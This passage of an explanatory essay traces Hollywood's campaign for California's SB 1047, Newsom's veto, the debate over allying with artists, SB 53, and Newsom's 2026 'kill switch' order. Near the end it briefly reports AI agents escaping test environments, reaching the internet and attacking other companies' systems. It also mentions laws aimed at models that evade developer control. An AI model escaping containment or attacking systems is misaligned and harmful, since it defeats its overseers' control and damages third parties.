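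Newsom mentioned neither the artists nor the polls, and he did not respond to the artists' charge that he might side with "a few Silicon Valley giants". He largely agreed with them about the danger. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who said there was "no problem here to solve". This could be read as a reply to the artists, who had complained about billionaires calling the risks fantastical. But Wiener, the bill's author, and employees of AI companies had made the same case earlier, and Wiener was the only person Newsom said he agreed with.

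Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 when he rejected it was that it was aimed only at the largest models. Sean Astin had urged him in a separate letter to sign it because it was the only bill aimed at those models, though there is no sign that Newsom had read that letter. The artists' group appeal offered little to answer this objection, because they had written about danger, popularity and loyalty, but not about where to set the threshold.

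That may not have mattered, because many supporters doubted that Newsom meant it. Alexander could not think of anyone who opposed the bill for regulating too few small models, and TheZvi pointed out that Newsom had been worrying about its effect on small developers less than two weeks earlier. Commenters on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* suggested, more charitably, that he wanted rules that covered dangerous small models and exempted harmless uses of large ones. Those two aims are compatible, but they do not explain why he preferred no law on catastrophic risk to one that covered only the largest models.

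Newsom's veto message is a poor guide to who influenced him. OpenAI and Pelosi had made one of the opponents' main arguments, that regulation belonged with the federal government. Newsom vetoed the bill as they wanted, but he rejected that argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". The lack of any mention of the artists is therefore weak evidence that they didn't influence him.

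### How others explained the veto

Most accounts written afterwards attributed the veto to the technology industry and Newsom's ambitions. White and Korte emphasised his ties to the industry, its importance to the state's finances, and the risk of angering donors before a possible run for president. They called the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year" and mentioned the celebrities in one sentence. Transformer gave a similar but angrier account, and mentioned actors only as part of the coalition that lost. Ruffalo himself told readers in TIME to "follow the money".

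In KQED's *California Blinks*, Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, offered a less cynical explanation. He suggested that people in Sacramento could not predict the bill's effects and may have found a veto safer when so many in the industry warned of harm. On this view, the artists were at a particular disadvantage because they could not settle a technical question. KQED listed Hollywood celebrities among those who had lobbied the governor's office heavily, but did not say what difference they made.

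Alexander came closest to treating Hollywood as a political force. He called SAG-AFTRA's endorsement "major" and the union politically influential, but he explained the veto by citing Conway and the favours Newsom owed him. Michaël Trazzi, who spent months on a documentary about the bill, did not mention the artists in his published notes, *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary* (2025). He traced the opponents' talking points from Andreessen Horowitz to Fei-Fei Li, then to members of Congress and finally to Pelosi.

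Many of these writers had wanted the bill signed, and may have found it easier to blame lobbying than to accept that the governor honestly disagreed with them. But Newsom's closeness to the industry and his worries about competitiveness are well documented, and both predate the letter.

None of this proves that the letter had no influence. A governor either signs a bill or doesn't, so a veto looks the same whether the letter made him somewhat more likely to sign or had no effect. The Manifold prices help show how little evidence the veto provides. Suppose the chance of a veto was 77 percent without the letter and 67 percent with it, which would be a remarkable effect for a letter from 125 entertainers. A veto would still have been likely, and seeing one favours "no effect" over "a ten-point effect" by only 77 to 67, or about 1.15 to 1.

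The near-silence about the artists is weak evidence too. People explaining a veto look for those who wanted it and have little reason to describe pressure that failed. Newsom had no reason to reveal any hesitation the film stars had caused, and a private conversation would leave no public record. The silence does count a little against the idea that the artists nearly changed his mind, because the bill's backers would have had good reason to say so. In his statement on the veto, Wiener praised leaders "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists" for finding their voice on AI safety, but he did not claim that they had come close to persuading Newsom.

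## Whether allying with Hollywood helped AI safety after the veto

On the day of the veto, Wiener counted Hollywood's support among the campaign's gains. The next day Dean Ball, the Mercatus Center researcher who had opposed SB 1047, warned in his newsletter that allies like these could spoil the AI safety movement. Scott Alexander, who had wanted the bill signed, disagreed.

### Ball's warning

After the veto, some of the bill's supporters threatened to come back with something bigger. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about catastrophic risk should now join a "popular front" behind an omnibus bill that would combine SB 1047 with rules to satisfy unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that he had seen the beginnings of such an alliance when Encode Justice recruited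 the actors.

Ball thought the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some did not believe in it at all. In his view they simply disliked technology, especially AI, so they would support anything that "hurts AI". A movement that relied on them could become "just another generic left-wing cause". He conceded that this might work politically, but he feared the resulting laws. He expected rules on every use of AI, with businesses filing paperwork each time they wanted to do something new with a computer. California already required its contractors to document their uses of generative AI.

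Ball considered AI safety campaigners mostly pro-science and optimistic about technology. He suggested that they break SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and he thought serious work on any one of these would probably produce something sensible.

He described the actors without naming or quoting any of them. The best example of what he meant is Adam Conover, who had mocked talk of a robot uprising in his video for the bill. But SB 1047 didn't depend on an uprising, and Conover also saw "real risks". Someone can laugh at killer robots and still worry about a cyberattack on the power grid.

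The actors' public statements don't fit well with the charge that they dislike technology. Their letter praised AI's potential and relied on warnings from AI companies' employees. Jason George told The Verge, "I'm not afraid of AI", and Joely Fisher said that guardrails would not stifle innovation. But they were trying to persuade a governor who worried about innovation, so they had good reason to sound moderate.

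Ball was probably right that most of the signatories were not experts. The claim that many had read the whole bill comes from one anonymous, sympathetic source, and reading a bill about safety tests does not teach anyone much about biological weapons. But non-experts on both sides took their arguments from experts they trusted. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Pelosi and the members of Congress who opposed the bill had relied on an op-ed by Fei-Fei Li.

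The actors also did not start the division that worried Ball. On a Lawfare podcast about the veto, the law professor Kevin Frazier said SB 1047 had become "a litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community. If so, the fight over the bill would have alienated people like Ball even without the actors.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered that "coalition politics doesn't require perfect agreement". He wrote that the United States had fought the Nazis alongside some unsavoury socialists and had remained capitalist and democratic. A year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never have accepted such an alliance. He changed his mind when two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs, covered the bill sympathetically. Socialists had accused AI safety campaigners of exaggerating the technology's power in order to advertise it, and he thought the campaigners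 had now answered this by opposing the companies. He admitted that the Jacobin article was a weak example, since its writer, Garrison Lovely, is an effective altruist himself.

Alexander was more persuasive about Ball's alternative. The bill's supporters had already weakened it considerably, and he thought the industry had ignored the concessions and kept saying the bill would destroy California. Ball therefore had to show that a slightly weaker bill would win over some opponents. Alexander proposed comparing what Ball's side and the socialists each offered, then taking the better deal. The California Chamber of Commerce still rejected the bill outright after Wiener's concessions in August 2024, which supports Alexander's view of the industry.

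Ball also worried that allies help to write the laws, which the wartime comparison does not address. This had already happened with SB 1047. According to Alexander, CalCompute was the idea of the progressive group among the bill's three sponsors, and someone had made a deal to include it. The artists asked for no clause of their own, so allying with them required no such deal.

### What supporters said they had gained

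In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener said the debate had "dramatically advanced" AI safety internationally and had forced the big AI companies to be specific about the protections they could offer. He expected the coalition's work to "continue to bear fruit". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the bill had "inspired a national movement", and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said it had energised young people. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action saw mainly a demonstration of the technology industry's power, and of the four, only Wiener mentioned Hollywood.

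Campaigners made these statements on the day they lost, when they had every reason to look for gains. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, at least gave some figures in their joint release. More than 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September, and more than 7,000 had signed a petition. That is a respectable effort in a state of 40 million people, but the sponsors did not say how many of the callers had heard about the bill from an actor.

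Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt made their case in TIME after the veto. They began by saying that AI's threat to their jobs had given actors "a crash course" in its downsides. They argued that job losses were only one of the problems ahead, and cited a statement in which leading scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They compared SB 1047 to a seat belt, and the industry's warnings about innovation to chemical companies' defense of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that now contaminate water and soil.

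Ball's description does not fit these two, who knew the argument about catastrophic risk and believed it. They were less careful in describing Newsom's position. They wrote that he had denied that the harms were based in "science and fact", but in his veto message he had rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

They ended with a promise that when similar legislation next came up for a vote, "we will fight in greater numbers".

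Kohler and Klaus (2024) were already drawing four lessons for that legislation in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They wanted both sides to be more open about how they weighed innovation against safety. They thought future bills should keep SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach, and that legislators should remember that ordinary liability law already requires developers to take reasonable care. They also recommended another look at neglected parts of the bill, such as outside audits. They gave artists no role, which is unsurprising in an article about how to design a law.

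### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then used the group's recommendations for a new bill, SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
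|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above the same number of operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write a protocol, publish a redacted copy and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but a public report on each new model |
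| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
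| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 is mostly about disclosure. A company must explain how it deals with catastrophic risks and then do what it said, but the law sets no required level of safety. It is weaker than Wiener's earlier drafts, which would have required audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. SB 53 is more modern than SB 1047 in that it explicitly covers models that evade their developers' control and requires companies to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

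The bill passed the Senate 29–8 and the Assembly 45–7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

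SB 1047 won slightly more ayes than SB 53 in both houses, with 30 in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly. The legislature passed both bills, so the success of SB 53 depended on the governor.

Most explanations of that success concern the content of the bill. Fisher Phillips, also a law firm, called SB 53 a "strategic shift" after criticism of SB 1047's heavy-handed mandates. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, supported SB 53 because it relied on disclosure and followed the approach of Newsom's own working group. Shen and Lim reported in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that OpenAI and Meta gave "soft support", although industry lobby groups remained opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it, a slightly softer position than a year earlier, when it had said that amendments were useless.

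Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models. He later signed SB 53, which also leaves out smaller models, so its lighter requirements are a better explanation for his change of position.

The outcome fit Ball's argument better than Alexander's. SB 53 is close to the smaller bill Ball had suggested, without the audits, and further concessions won over some former opponents. But the campaign did not have to give up its left-wing allies to pass SB 53. The state labour federation and the service workers' union SEIU supported it, and it did not turn into an omnibus bill. Alexander had also predicted a policy victory "next year", and he got one, though it was smaller than he wanted.

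Wiener could also claim some of the results he had promised. Newsom's office said in May 2026 that other states had since modelled laws on SB 53 (Office of the Governor of California, 2026). The office has an interest in saying so, and even if it is right, Hollywood's contribution is hard to identify.

### What the artists did next

The committee's list of SB 53's supporters does not include SAG-AFTRA or any other performers' organisation. Encode Justice, which had helped organise the actors in 2024, was again a sponsor, so the campaign still had its connection to Hollywood. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments, and its list of organisations would not show an individual actor's support. Still, no documented link connects the artists' letter to SB 53. The committee's summary of the bill's origins goes from the veto to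 the working group to the new bill without mentioning artists.

SAG-AFTRA's known efforts in 2025 concerned its own industry. In March it helped present AB 412, a bill it was sponsoring to make AI developers more open about the copyrighted works they use for training. In October it praised Newsom for signing SB 683, which lets courts order the removal of unauthorised replicas while a case is under way. Sean Astin, who had written his own letter for SB 1047, was by then the union's president. He said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'* that SB 683 showed California "stands with performers". Politico Pro's *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over* described other entertainment workers asking legislators for help with copyright.

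Gordon-Levitt kept campaigning about AI, but now about children and chatbots. In October 2025 he accused Newsom of being "too scared" to sign a bill that would have made technology companies change their products for children. He suspected that the governor feared the industry's new political funds, much as he and Ruffalo had blamed money for the earlier veto. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared'* dated his involvement in the debate to a recent New York Times video about Meta's chatbots and did not mention SB 1047. This may just be loose writing, but it does not suggest that the 2024 campaign made a deep impression on the entertainment press.

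Other signatories may have fought for later laws on catastrophic risk, but evidence that they did is lacking. From what is known, Ball had little reason to worry that actors would take over the AI safety movement. The union mostly returned to its earlier concerns, and there is little sign in the fight for SB 53 of the "greater numbers" that Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt had promised.

### The shutdown requirement returns

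On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend stronger AI safety rules by 16 November. He asked them how the state could require independent checks on AI companies and a "kill switch" for dangerous models, an idea from the bill he had vetoed. The order did not require a shutdown mechanism (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

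In *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, CalMatters reporter Jeanne Kuang (2026) attributed the governor's change of mind to growing public alarm. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown. These events were recent and specific, and they concerned the danger that a shutdown requirement addresses, so they explain the governor's change of mind much better than a two-year-old letter from actors does.

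Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They go well beyond SB 1047, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the proposals, the state could itself order a shutdown in an emergency and would set minimum standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and use.

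The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, but it would hold this power in reserve at first. Grassroots campaigners complained in AI Special Session's online appeal *Newsom* that the governor's report did not recommend an immediate cap.

The four outside advisers were three professors and a former White House technology official. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported praise from safety groups and policy experts but none from artists.

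The politics had become more partisan by then, as Ball had feared. Newsom accused President Trump of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves, and Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". But this quarrel was about federal policy and competition with China, and it is hard to blame the actors for it.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act on the recommendations in January 2027. Newsom wanted a special session of the legislature before he left office, but he told the Sacramento Press Club in late November, "I need a partner", as Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported. By early December he was planning another executive order to let state agencies start preparing for laws the legislature had not yet passed, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026).
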